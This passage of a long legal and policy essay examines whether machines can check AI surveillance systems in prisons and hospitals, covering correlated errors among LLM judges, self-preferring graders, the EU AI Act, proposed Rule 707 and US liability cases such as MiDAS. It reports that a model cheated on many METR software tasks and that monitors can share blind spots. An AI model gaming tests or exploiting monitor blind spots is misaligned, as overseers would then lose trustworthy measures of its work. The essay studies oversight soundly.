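Much of the evidence comes from people who saw a machine's answer before deciding whether to accept it. Green describes some promising changes, such as asking people to make a preliminary judgment before they see the machine's. An officer who has already written down why a prisoner seems safe can compare those reasons with a high risk score. Dividing the work may also help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they warn that this is only an association. On a ward, software might measure breathing all night while the nurse judges whether a patient is distressed, so neither would be checking a judgment that the other makes better.

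An institution can also limit how a reviewer may override the software. Since American judges often used their discretion to detain people whom a tool would have released, a prison might let one officer relax a restriction but require two to impose a harsher one than the software recommends. For a self-harm alarm, though, it is safer to let any nurse start a check but require a second opinion to cancel an alert without visiting the patient. Such rules make the remaining mistakes more likely to be the less harmful kind, although they don't help reviewers notice more errors.

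Green doubts that better design can fully solve the problem, and he proposes moving most of the control to before an algorithm is adopted. An agency would have to publish a written case for the algorithm, with evidence that it is suitable and, if staff are to oversee it, experimental evidence that they can. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

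Green would also match people's role to the decision. A trustworthy algorithm may decide mostly alone when the decision needs little discretion, but people should decide without the algorithm when it is not trustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. Restraining a patient or isolating a prisoner nearly always needs discretion, and few suppliers have independent evidence that their tools are accurate in such places. Under this scheme, most institutions should therefore not yet use software to decide on restraint, even if a nurse reviews the result.

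Green's scheme answers the accuracy problem better than a general duty of review does, because it requires the institution to show that its reviewers improve the result. It is weaker in prisons, where a public that cares little about prisoners could approve a bad system without much thought. The same could happen with the mandatory public comment period that Eiger and colleagues recommend before a prison awards a technology contract, though prisoners' families might use it. Green's scheme also sets no comparable test for staff who work without software. A hospital that rejects an alarm for lack of evidence goes back to night rounds whose failures may be just as poorly measured.

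Control over the whole system is also slow. A monthly audit may reveal that software has started locking doors too often, but it can't help a patient locked in tonight, so someone on the ward must still be able to open the door.

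## Can machines do the checking?

Brobst demands enough human control to ensure that technology works. Surveillance "conducted and assessed only by machines" is a hard case for that demand. She observes that AI makes it harder to establish whether a system works, but then turns to whom an injured person could sue and doesn't ask whether machines might assess each other well. They might, and people often miss a machine's mistakes and sometimes add their own. A hospital that doubts its night staff's reviews could reasonably consider buying a second machine instead of hiring a second nurse.

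### What the second machine would do

Machine assessment means using an automated system to judge whether that system or another is working properly. It can take several forms, which fail in different ways.

Software can monitor another system's outputs while staff are using that system. If a camera system alerts nurses to self-harm, a second program could analyze the same video and raise an alert when the first system misses an attempt, or hold back an alert that looks mistaken. A program that receives only the alerts can find false ones but not missed attempts, and a human reviewer who sees only the alerts has the same limit. To find missed attempts, the program also needs video from rooms where the camera system raised no alert.

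Software can also test the camera system, before the hospital buys it or at intervals afterwards, by running thousands of recordings through it and counting the mistakes. A hospital could repeat the test overnight after every update. The result depends on which recordings are used and who labelled them. If the recordings show only violent movement, a system that misses a patient quietly swallowing tablets will pass.

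Finally, a system can report on itself. A signal that a camera has power and a connection is useful, because simple circuits can check both. A confidence rating is harder to use, because nobody can tell from the system alone whether its ratings are well calibrated. A system that misses an overdose will report that nothing is wrong, perhaps with high confidence.

### The case for machine assessment

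The case for machine checking is strongest where there is too much for people to check. The Verus pilot monitored 2.5 million prison telephone calls in a year. If a call lasts ten minutes and a full-time listener works 2,000 hours a year, hearing every call once would take about 208 people. A prison would never pay for that, so people would hear a small sample at most. Software could go through every call, flagged or not, and apply the same criteria at any hour. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which AI graded text that other software had produced, and noted that in medicine, too, grading by experts is slow and expensive, though it remains the most trusted method.

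Continuous checking also finds some faults sooner. If an update makes a hospital's door-locking software lock twice as many doors, a monthly audit may not reveal it for four weeks. A program that compares each hour's lockings with the previous month's could warn staff the same night, even without AI. Machine assessment can also protect privacy, because fewer officers have to listen to calls or watch bedrooms to check whether the equipment works.

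These advantages depend on the checker detecting the first machine's errors. If it has the same blind spot, it will miss the same kind of incident every time, however long it runs.

### Errors that two machines share

An alarm might miss 10% of self-harm incidents, and a checker that watches the same rooms might also miss 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker will miss 10% of the incidents that the alarm missed, so only 1% of all incidents will escape both. But if both rely on cameras that can't see under a blanket, the checker might miss 60% of the incidents that the alarm missed, and 6% of all incidents would escape both. The checker may still miss only 10% of incidents overall, but most of those will be incidents that the alarm missed too.

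The share of incidents that both machines miss is *mc*, where *m* is the share that the alarm misses and *c* is the share of those that the checker also misses. A supplier is likely to advertise the checker's overall miss rate, which can be very different from *c*. To measure *c*, a hospital needs a list of incidents that the alarm missed, drawn from a source other than the two machines, such as medical records or nurses' rounds.

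A checker that can raise alerts will also raise false ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 residents, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of them produced about ten false alerts a night. Adding a second such system would bring the total to nearly 20 if their false alerts were unrelated. A checker that could only cancel alerts would reduce the number of false ones, but it would also cancel some real ones.

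Researchers have recently measured how far AI models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, as judges. Each judge had to choose the better of two answers to a question, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted ones. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving five openly available models two different sets of instructions. Across 1,133 pairs of answers, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. For *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

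*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The ten judges were therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind would help less and less, and with a correlation of 0.21, the formula gives a total below five independent judges however many are added.

The most accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three competing companies, and each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. If two alarms each missed 10% of incidents and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would miss about 6%. The worse of the two figures for the hospital's alarm is therefore about what current models would produce if their errors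 were as correlated when watching bedrooms as when comparing written answers. Nobody seems to have measured whether they are.

A panel's accuracy depends on more than the independence of its members. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Voting can also reduce accuracy. On a second set of questions, the same three models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

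An earlier study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the problem grows as models improve. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them. The researchers also used some models to grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake, so less accurate models scored too high. It also marked down right answers to questions it had got wrong, so more accurate models scored too low. A hospital that tested new software with an older, weaker grader could therefore reject an improvement.

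Buying a different type of AI may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two machine judges of a cheaper, faster type. The language models also made nearly all the errors that one of the cheaper judges had made with confidence. The study could not establish why. The judges may all have read their instructions too literally or had similar training, or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. In the last case, some of the machines' "errors" would be faults in the standard used to assess them.

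A hospital can probably make its checks more independent by using different evidence than by adding another AI model. A pressure sensor in a mattress doesn't depend on light, and a contact switch shows whether a door is locked, whatever the software has recorded. These devices detect much less than a camera, but they seldom fail for the same reasons. They can still fail together if they share a power supply or a network. A nurse walking round the ward also provides different evidence, without relying on either the power supply or the network.

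### How often AI graders agree with experts

Most research on AI graders in health care concerns written material, such as medical summaries and answers to patients, so it applies more directly to software that tests or audits than to live monitoring. Li and colleagues found that simple agreement between graders and experts ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies that reported it, with a median of 83%. Graders did better on narrow factual questions. One agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements in summaries of hospital stays, while agreement on mental-health counselling was 73%. Judging whether a patient needed to be restrained is more like grading counselling, because it requires judgement about a person's state of mind.

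A grader that approves everything can also score high on simple agreement. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which adjusts for chance and is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement chance would produce. In one study in the review, 80% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only 0.59. The result also depends on which experts the grader is compared with. Another grader agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of the experts in only 51%, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the higher figure.

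Experts don't always agree with each other, so perfect agreement with them is too strict a standard for a machine. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) tested AI judges on emotional support, using two clinically trained raters. On the aspect the experts found hardest to judge, their agreement with each other (kappa) was only 0.40. The AI judges' agreement with the experts' average rating was 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for lay people. Both experts rated only 60 cases, but the comparison with lay people is relevant to prisons, where the alternative to an AI grader at night is often an officer without clinical training.

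Results in mental health vary widely. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbot users who show signs of psychosis, describes a medical study in which a panel of three models exceeded the level of agreement between clinicians. It also describes a mental-health study that found very little agreement between AI and human raters, and suggests that a ten-point scale and vague criteria may have been the cause. If so, a grader's reliability depends partly on the people who write its instructions.

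An institution may also be offered a grader that no expert has examined. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted the experts who helped validate the AI graders in 49 studies. Thirteen of the studies had none, and another 21 had between one and four.

### When a model grades its own work

If a prison uses one AI model both to assess prisoners and to audit the assessments, the model may approve its own mistakes. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 doctors compare four AI systems' answers to clinical questions, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They gave three of the systems the same comparisons. The doctors rated GPT-5.5's answers lowest, but GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more favourably. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and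 −1 the reverse, GPT-5.5's rankings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the doctors', compared with 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining the models into a panel gave a correlation of −0.07, lower than Gemini's or Claude's alone.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. Each ranking contained only four systems, so swapping two of them changes the correlation considerably. The AI graders generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best, but its maker ran the survey, and only about 1% of the doctors contacted completed it. The doctors also often disagreed with each other. But the maker's involvement doesn't readily explain why GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers.

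A model may favour its own wrong answers because of poor judgement rather than bias, since a model that gets a question wrong will often be a poor judge of any answer to it. To separate the two causes, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the grader chose that instead. On average, poor judgement accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance, though some bias remained. The models were also mostly older than those in the doctors' study. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated the same output as more correct and less harmful when it appeared as their own work.

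For a prisoner with a wrong risk score, it makes little difference whether the auditing software approved the score out of bias or because it couldn't detect the error. The cause matters more to whoever has to fix the audit. Auditing with a different model from the one that produced the score should reduce bias towards a model's own work, but it will help much less with cases that are hard for all models. Those cases need a person or a different kind of evidence.

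### Somebody has to define success

Someone must choose a standard before a grader can apply it, and the choice can greatly change the result. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do a software task that the model can complete in half of its attempts. In many attempts the model cheated by doing something the test did not allow.

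METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. All three estimates came from the same evaluation, but the highest was about 24 times the lowest.

A hospital faces the same problem when it tests an alarm. Suppose there are 100 incidents of self-harm. The alarm sounds in time in 50, only after a nurse has found the patient in 30, and not at all in 20. It detects 50% of incidents if late alerts count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 71% if the hospital leaves them out. Software can calculate all three figures. But the hospital bought the alarm to prevent injuries, and a late alert doesn't prevent them, so the right figure is 50%. Someone who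 knows why the hospital has the alarm needs to decide how to count late alerts, preferably before seeing the results.

A second AI model could suggest a definition, possibly a good one, but it would have to infer the alarm's purpose from what people had told it, and patients, nurses and managers may want different things from it. Testing can't settle how many needless visits to bedrooms are worth one prevented injury, because that is a question about how to treat people.

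### What the law asks of testing

The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to show that each system complies with the Act before they put it on the market, a procedure called conformity assessment. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including law enforcement, suppliers carry out this assessment themselves. Outside assessment is mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices. The maker of a prison risk score could therefore approve its own product, while the maker of a bedroom camera that measures breathing might need an outside body's approval.

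The Act is stricter about the tests themselves. Suppliers must test a system against measures and thresholds that suit its purpose and that they defined beforehand. This would stop a supplier from waiting for the results before deciding whether late alerts count. The Act doesn't require people to run the tests, so a supplier could probably use AI graders, but it would have to sign a declaration that the system complies. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Changes that the supplier planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial, so software that keeps learning could change a lot between assessments.

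In the United States, M-25-21 requires federal agencies to include an independent review in their impact assessments of high-impact AI. The reviewer must not have been directly involved in developing the system, but may work for the same agency. One office of ICE could therefore review a detention program that another office uses. An inside reviewer can see records that an outsider can't, but may answer to the same managers as the office that uses the program. The reviewer could presumably use software to examine thousands of the program's past recommendations. If that software came from the company that built the program, the review would not be truly independent.

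Suppliers can restrict what outside evaluators publish. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A prison that hires an evaluator should check whether the contract lets the supplier block an unfavourable report.

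American courts may eventually have a rule about machine evidence. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires reliable methods and sufficient data when an expert witness relies on AI. It is less clear whether that rule applies when a party submits the machine's output on its own, or calls a witness who can operate the machine but not explain it. The case manager in Buell's bracelet hearing was such a witness, although that was a state case. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output itself.

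The proposal has made slow progress. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee that drafts the evidence rules voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now, revised the draft, and planned to consult technology experts at its autumn meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version is more than three years away from the earliest date it could take effect.

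Some commenters on the proposal wanted courts always to require an expert. Others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough, or that AI might one day be "self-validating", which would make a rule requiring experts out of date. As a compromise, the revised draft would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not proved reliability, though an expert could still do so with validation studies.

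Under the draft's explanatory note, a judge should consider whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the other side has had access to it. These are also good questions for a prison to ask before buying software, but it would find few of the answers in a report that the system generated about itself.

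Even if the rule takes effect, it will do little for most prisoners, because it would apply at trial in federal courts. The rules of evidence don't apply to prison disciplinary hearings or to federal hearings on sentencing or revoking probation. A prisoner might benefit if he sued and the prison relied on its software's output at trial.

None of these rules forbids machine assessment, but they all call for somebody outside the machine to answer for the test. The courts that decided *Ewert* and *Bridges* would probably expect the same. The independent verification that the court accepted in *Bridges* might include automated tests that another organisation designed and ran. A status report from the supplier's own software seems unlikely to qualify.

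### Three answers to the hard case

One possible answer is that machine assessment can never meet Brobst's standard. If human control is a separate condition of lawfulness, this follows almost by definition, because a machine checker is not a human, however good it is. If control is instead a means of making the technology work, one can still argue that the checker needs checking, and so would any machine added to check it, so eventually a person has to decide what counts as success and whether the evidence is good enough.

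That argument is sound, but it requires a person only at some point in the chain, not at every output, so it doesn't rule out machines doing most of the checking. A ban on machine assessment would also make residents less safe in some ways. For example, the hospital would have to give up the program that counts door lockings, and would take longer to find out that an update had gone wrong.

At the other extreme, someone could argue that only results matter. If patients suffer fewer injuries and needless restraints in a hospital where machines do all the checking, it is odd to call the arrangement unlawful because no person took part. This view fits Huq's proposal for a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and it would not preserve human reviews that make things worse. But judging by results requires accurate records. A broken arm will appear in the medical records whatever the software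 reports, but a needless restraint may not. If software locks a calm patient in a room and records that it prevented an assault, the mistake will be counted as a success.

Results are also slow to arrive, so although they can confirm that a system was safe, they are a poor way to discover that one is unsafe. A hospital that normally has 12 serious injuries a year will have 18 or more in about one year in 16 by chance alone, if the injuries occur independently of each other. If a new system raised the expected number to 18, the managers might still be unable to tell this from bad luck after a full year. By then, about six more people would have been seriously hurt.

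The most convincing answer lies between these two. Machines can do most of the checking if people set the test, examine a sample of the results themselves and can stop the system. Having people set the test deals with the problem that METR's figures illustrate. The power to stop the system is necessary on either reading of Brobst's standard. The sample is meant to catch errors that the machines share, but it is also the easiest condition for an institution to satisfy on paper without achieving anything.

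Checking a random sample works well for common errors but badly for rare ones, such as missed incidents. If people examine 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all outputs are wrong. But the alarm in the earlier example monitored 1,000 residents and missed about 73 cases of self-harm a year, or one for every 5,000 nights of a resident's stay. Staff who watched 300 randomly chosen nights of video would have about a 6% chance of seeing even one miss. To have a 95% chance, they would need to watch about 15,000 nights.

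Staff can test the alarm much better by acting out incidents. If they stage 59 and the alarm detects them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of incidents like those. That result may not hold for real incidents, because staff may not behave as a patient in distress does, so the hospital should also look up what the alarm and the checker did at the time of every injury in its medical records. Both methods rely on evidence that doesn't come from the machines. They are also much less work than reviewing 120 alerts in a shift, so the staff involved have time to think.

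Sampling protects residents as a group but does little for the person whose case is not in the sample. Machine assessment may make mistakes rarer, but if software wrongly locks that person in a room, someone on the ward still needs the power to open the door.

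## Who answers for harm when no person directed the machine?

Brobst writes that if only machines watched an institution and assessed the results, anyone they harmed "would have to seek remedies from inventors and manufacturers". She doesn't explain why the institution would not be liable. She also notes that lawsuits over autonomous cars and drones have relied on negligent supervision as well as defective design. The person who supervises a machine usually works for whoever uses it. If Brobst is right that only the makers could be sued, an institution could avoid liability by removing its staff.

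Suppose a county jail in the United States has replaced its hourly night rounds with a monitor that measures prisoners' breathing through a camera. A second program checks the monitor. A prisoner with diabetes, serving six months for theft, falls seriously ill soon after midnight. Over four hours his breathing becomes fast and deep, then faint. The monitor registers the movement of his blanket in the draught from a vent as normal breathing. The second program uses the same video, makes the same error and reports no fault. All night the officer in the control room sees a green light beside the man's cell number. At six another officer brings breakfast and finds him dead.

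### What the officers knew

The family would probably begin with section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with state authority. The man was serving a sentence, so the Eighth Amendment applies, and under *Farmer* the family must show that an official knew of a substantial risk and failed to respond reasonably. The officer in the control room knew of no risk. Neither carelessness nor medical malpractice is enough, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Estelle v. Gamble* in 1976. The checker also helps his defence, because it gave him a reason to believe the man was well. The jail's server held a video from which a doctor could have recognised the emergency, but the test depends on what an official actually knew.

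The family has two possible arguments under *Farmer*. First, an official can't plead ignorance if he strongly suspected the truth and refused to check, so the officer would have difficulty doing so if he had heard the man groaning and trusted the green light anyway. Second, the danger need not be specific to one prisoner, as long as everyone in the same position faces it. A manager who had read that the monitor misses one emergency in ten might therefore have known enough, even if he had never heard of this man. In a jail with 20 emergencies a year, such a monitor misses two on average, and the chance of a year without a miss is only about 12% (0.9²⁰). The manager would then have to show that he had responded reasonably, perhaps by keeping some of the rounds. A manager who had seen only reports of "no fault" would probably not be liable.

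The family might have had a better claim if the man had died before his conviction. In medical claims by people awaiting trial, several federal appeals courts since 2015 have applied an objective test of whether a reasonable official would have recognised the danger. Other courts still require proof that the official actually knew of it. For an involuntary patient in a state hospital, a court would ask whether a professional had exercised judgment about the patient's care.

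### Suing the county

The jail's decision to replace its rounds with a monitor is a more promising basis for a lawsuit. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people can sue a local government under section 1983 for its own policies and customs, but not merely because one of its employees did wrong. A decision by the sheriff, or whoever else has final authority over the jail, to rely on the monitor alone can count as policy, even though no person directed the monitor on the night of the death.

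Buying a monitor is not in itself unconstitutional, however, and the Court has made it hard to hold a county liable for a lawful decision that turned out badly. In *Bryan County v. Brown* (1997), an Oklahoma sheriff had hired a relative with a record that included assault, and the new deputy injured a woman while pulling her from a vehicle. The Court held that the county was liable for the hiring only if an injury of that kind was a plainly obvious consequence of it. The dead man's family would have to show that a death like his was a similarly obvious consequence of giving up the rounds. Poor test results, a nurse's written warning, or an earlier emergency that the monitor had missed would help.

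The family could also argue that the county failed to train or supervise its staff. In the leading case, *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989), a woman kept slumping to the floor of an Ohio police station, and nobody called for medical help. The city let shift commanders decide when to call for help, though they had no special training for making that decision. The Court held that a city is liable for inadequate training only if it was deliberately indifferent to people's rights, and it later explained that showing this usually takes a pattern of similar violations. A first death caused by a new monitor would not show a pattern, so the family would have to argue that the need for training was obvious, because an officer who doesn't know that a blanket can mislead the camera has no reason to go and look.

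Deliberate indifference means something different for a county than for an officer. The Court acknowledged in *Farmer* that the test for cities is objective, so a county can be liable for an obvious danger even if no official noticed it. Courts disagree about whether some individual must also have violated the Constitution. In 2017, a divided federal appeals court in Chicago considered the case of Nicholas Glisson, a seriously ill man who died 37 days after entering Indiana's prison system. It held that a jury could find the prison's private medical company liable for having no guidelines for coordinating the care of such patients, even if no individual doctor or nurse was liable. The county in the invented case had similarly divided the man's care among a monitor, a checker and an officer, none of which could detect that he was ill.

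The family must also prove that the rounds would have saved him. Suppose only the rounds at one and two o'clock would have come in time. If an officer had a 50% chance of noticing the illness on each round, the chance that at least one round would have saved him was 75%, and the family can show that the decision probably caused his death. If the chance was 25% on each round, the combined chance was 44%, and the claim fails even though the county took away almost an even chance of survival. Some states allow compensation for a lost chance in medical cases.

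If the man had died in a state prison, none of the claims against the county would be available, because a state is not a "person" that can be sued under section 1983. The family could sue individual officials, or bring a negligence claim under the state's own law, which often caps the damages. The federal government accepts liability for negligence in its prisons, but not for decisions that involve a policy choice, and a court might well treat replacing rounds with a monitor as such a decision. The same death could therefore lead to three different lawsuits, depending on whether a county, a state or the federal government ran the facility.

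### Immunity for officials and contractors

Even an official who violated the Constitution may not have to pay damages, because qualified immunity protects officials unless the law was clearly established when they acted. In *Taylor v. Barkes* (2015), a man had killed himself in a Delaware jail after the jail's medical contractor allegedly screened him badly. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the prison officials were immune because none of its earlier decisions had established a right to the proper implementation of adequate suicide-prevention procedures. A sheriff who replaced rounds with a monitor could make the same argument, and the newer the technology, the less likely that an earlier decision had found its use unconstitutional. The county could not make that argument, because local governments have no qualified immunity.

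Private companies also usually lack immunity. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a Tennessee prisoner sued two guards employed by the company that ran his prison, alleging that they had injured him with overly tight restraints. The U.S. Supreme Court denied the guards immunity by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that public officials need immunity so that fear of lawsuits doesn't make them timid. A private company, he argued, can insure itself against claims and risks losing its contract to a competitor if its guards are too timid. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the guards were doing the same work as public guards.

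Breyer's argument about competition is weaker where very few companies dominate a market, as in prison communications. But the rest of his reasoning applies well to a supplier that runs a jail's monitoring service with little supervision. A supplier that only sold the jail software might not be acting with state authority. The family could then sue it under ordinary product or negligence law, but not for violating the Constitution.

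Federal contractors can also argue that they did what the government told them to do. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this argument in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026). Immigration detainees in Colorado claimed that GEO, which runs their detention centre for ICE, had forced them to work. GEO relied on *Yearsley*, a 1940 decision. Law Dork's *SCOTUS rejects GEO Group immunity argument* explains that, under *Yearsley*, a federal contractor is not liable for conduct that the government lawfully "authorized and directed". The trial judge rejected GEO's argument because ICE did not explicitly require its labour policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*. GEO wanted to appeal that ruling before any trial.

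The Court refused because *Yearsley* provides a defence, not an immunity. Justice Elena Kagan explained that an immunity spares a defendant from answering for its conduct at all, while a defence requires it to show that the conduct was lawful. Litigation Conferences' *SCOTUS Rejects Contractor Immunity Sought by Prison Company* quotes her explanation that the protection ends if the government's authorisation was illegal or the contractor went beyond it. No justice thought that GEO could appeal at this stage. In *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal*, the law professor Ronald Mann expects the ruling to guide lawsuits against other detention centres.

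If the man had died in such a centre, the monitor's supplier would need to show that the government had lawfully approved the way the monitor worked. A contract that asked only for continuous monitoring would be unlikely to count as approval to miss an emergency. The supplier would also be in a weaker bargaining position than a public official, who can often appeal immediately after losing an argument about immunity and delay the trial for years. A contractor has to go through the trial before appealing, or settle.

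### Michigan's fraud software

Lawsuits over an unemployment system in Michigan show what may happen when people do sue the vendors. Nobody was in custody, but the state had asked for nearly the arrangement that worries Brobst. Its invitation to bidders specified software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the resulting system, MiDAS, to look for fraud in October 2013. The software found that claimants had committed fraud if they didn't return a questionnaire or if they gave certain multiple-choice answers. By August 2015 it had flagged more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and a first state review found that 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

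Several claimants sued three contractors and 19 members of the agency's staff. Two of the contractors, FAST and CSG, were still in the case in March 2021. FAST had built MiDAS. CSG had managed the project and helped write the invitation to bidders. It had also recommended that, when the agency had no better information, it spread a person's earnings over a period, which could make people appear to have earned money in weeks when they had no work. Both companies argued that the agency, not they, had caused the harm.

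In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims. Judge David Lawson asked whether the harm would have happened without each company's work, and whether it was a foreseeable result of that work. The agency's final authority over the system did not protect the companies, because a client could be expected to follow the advice of experts it had hired. He thought FAST had a better argument than the other company, since it might have had little control over the policies it built into the software, but he left that question to a jury. FAST also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" who could violate anyone's rights, but an appeals court had already answered in 2019 that "MiDAS did not create itself".

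Finally, FAST argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Private companies may raise that defence, but Lawson held that it protects those who relied on the law as it then stood. Michigan law had required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a computer program was not a representative. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later denied both companies' requests to reconsider. By this reasoning, a supplier that advised the county jail to stop its rounds could be liable for the prisoner's death, while one that only sold it a camera would have a much better defence.

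Lawson dismissed the claims against three of the individual officials because they had not approved the unlawful policies. One of the three, who had led the unit that collected the money, testified that she had never heard of the error rate and had no power to stop collection. The claims against two supervisors remained. One was the agency's director, whose name appeared on the fraud forms under the words "authorized by". The other, a lawyer, said that he had advised against the automated fraud findings and that nobody had listened.

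In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, gave both supervisors qualified immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money, and no earlier case clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. The court did not decide whether the procedure was lawful, but it stood by its earlier view that cutting off benefits without a hearing violates established law even if a computer does it.

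The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending at that point, and no jury ever heard them. The four plaintiffs dropped the suit in return for $180,000, according to the InsuranceNewsNet headline *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Lawyers for both companies said they would have won at trial.

The state paid far more in a separate class action. A Michigan court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were due to share it after nearly nine years of litigation. That averages less than $6,700 each, even before lawyers' fees. The Michigan Supreme Court had strengthened the claimants' position by ruling that they could seek money from the state itself, as CBS News' *Michigan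 to pay $20M to people wrongly accused of fraud* reports.

In the best-documented American case, the institution that used the machine paid about 110 times what the companies that made it reportedly paid. The two settlements covered very different numbers of people, and a settlement doesn't prove who was legally responsible. But the case doesn't support the idea that automation leaves only the makers to sue. The agency's director said the lawsuit had revealed the limitations of its "existing computer system", although the software had done what the state's own tender asked for.

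### Suing the manufacturer

The dead man's family could still sue the monitor's manufacturer, as Brobst expects. Under the product liability law of most American states, they would have to prove that a defective design or the lack of a proper warning caused the death. Courts disagree about whether software supplied on its own is a "product". The family would need an expert with access to the program, and if different companies had made the monitor and the checker, each could blame the other. A careful manufacturer would also have warned in the manual that the monitor must not replace regular rounds, which would help both its own defence and the family's case against the county.

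The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, sets stricter rules for manufacturers of products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, the new directive expressly covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

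A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a monitor for medical emergencies, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. Not every missed emergency is a defect, because people are not entitled to expect a perfect monitor, but the manufacturer could hardly argue that mistaking a blanket for a breathing man was irrelevant.

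The rules on proof would help the family even more. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a court might therefore presume that a monitor they cover was defective if nobody could properly oversee it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or its connection with the death, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In many countries it can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover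 the defect.

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Privacy violations, discrimination, purely financial losses and loss of liberty do not by themselves give anyone a claim, though these are the harms that surveillance and control technology is most likely to cause. A patient whom software wrongly locked in a room for an hour could not use the directive unless the experience had made him ill. Michigan's claimants could not have used it to recover their benefits either.

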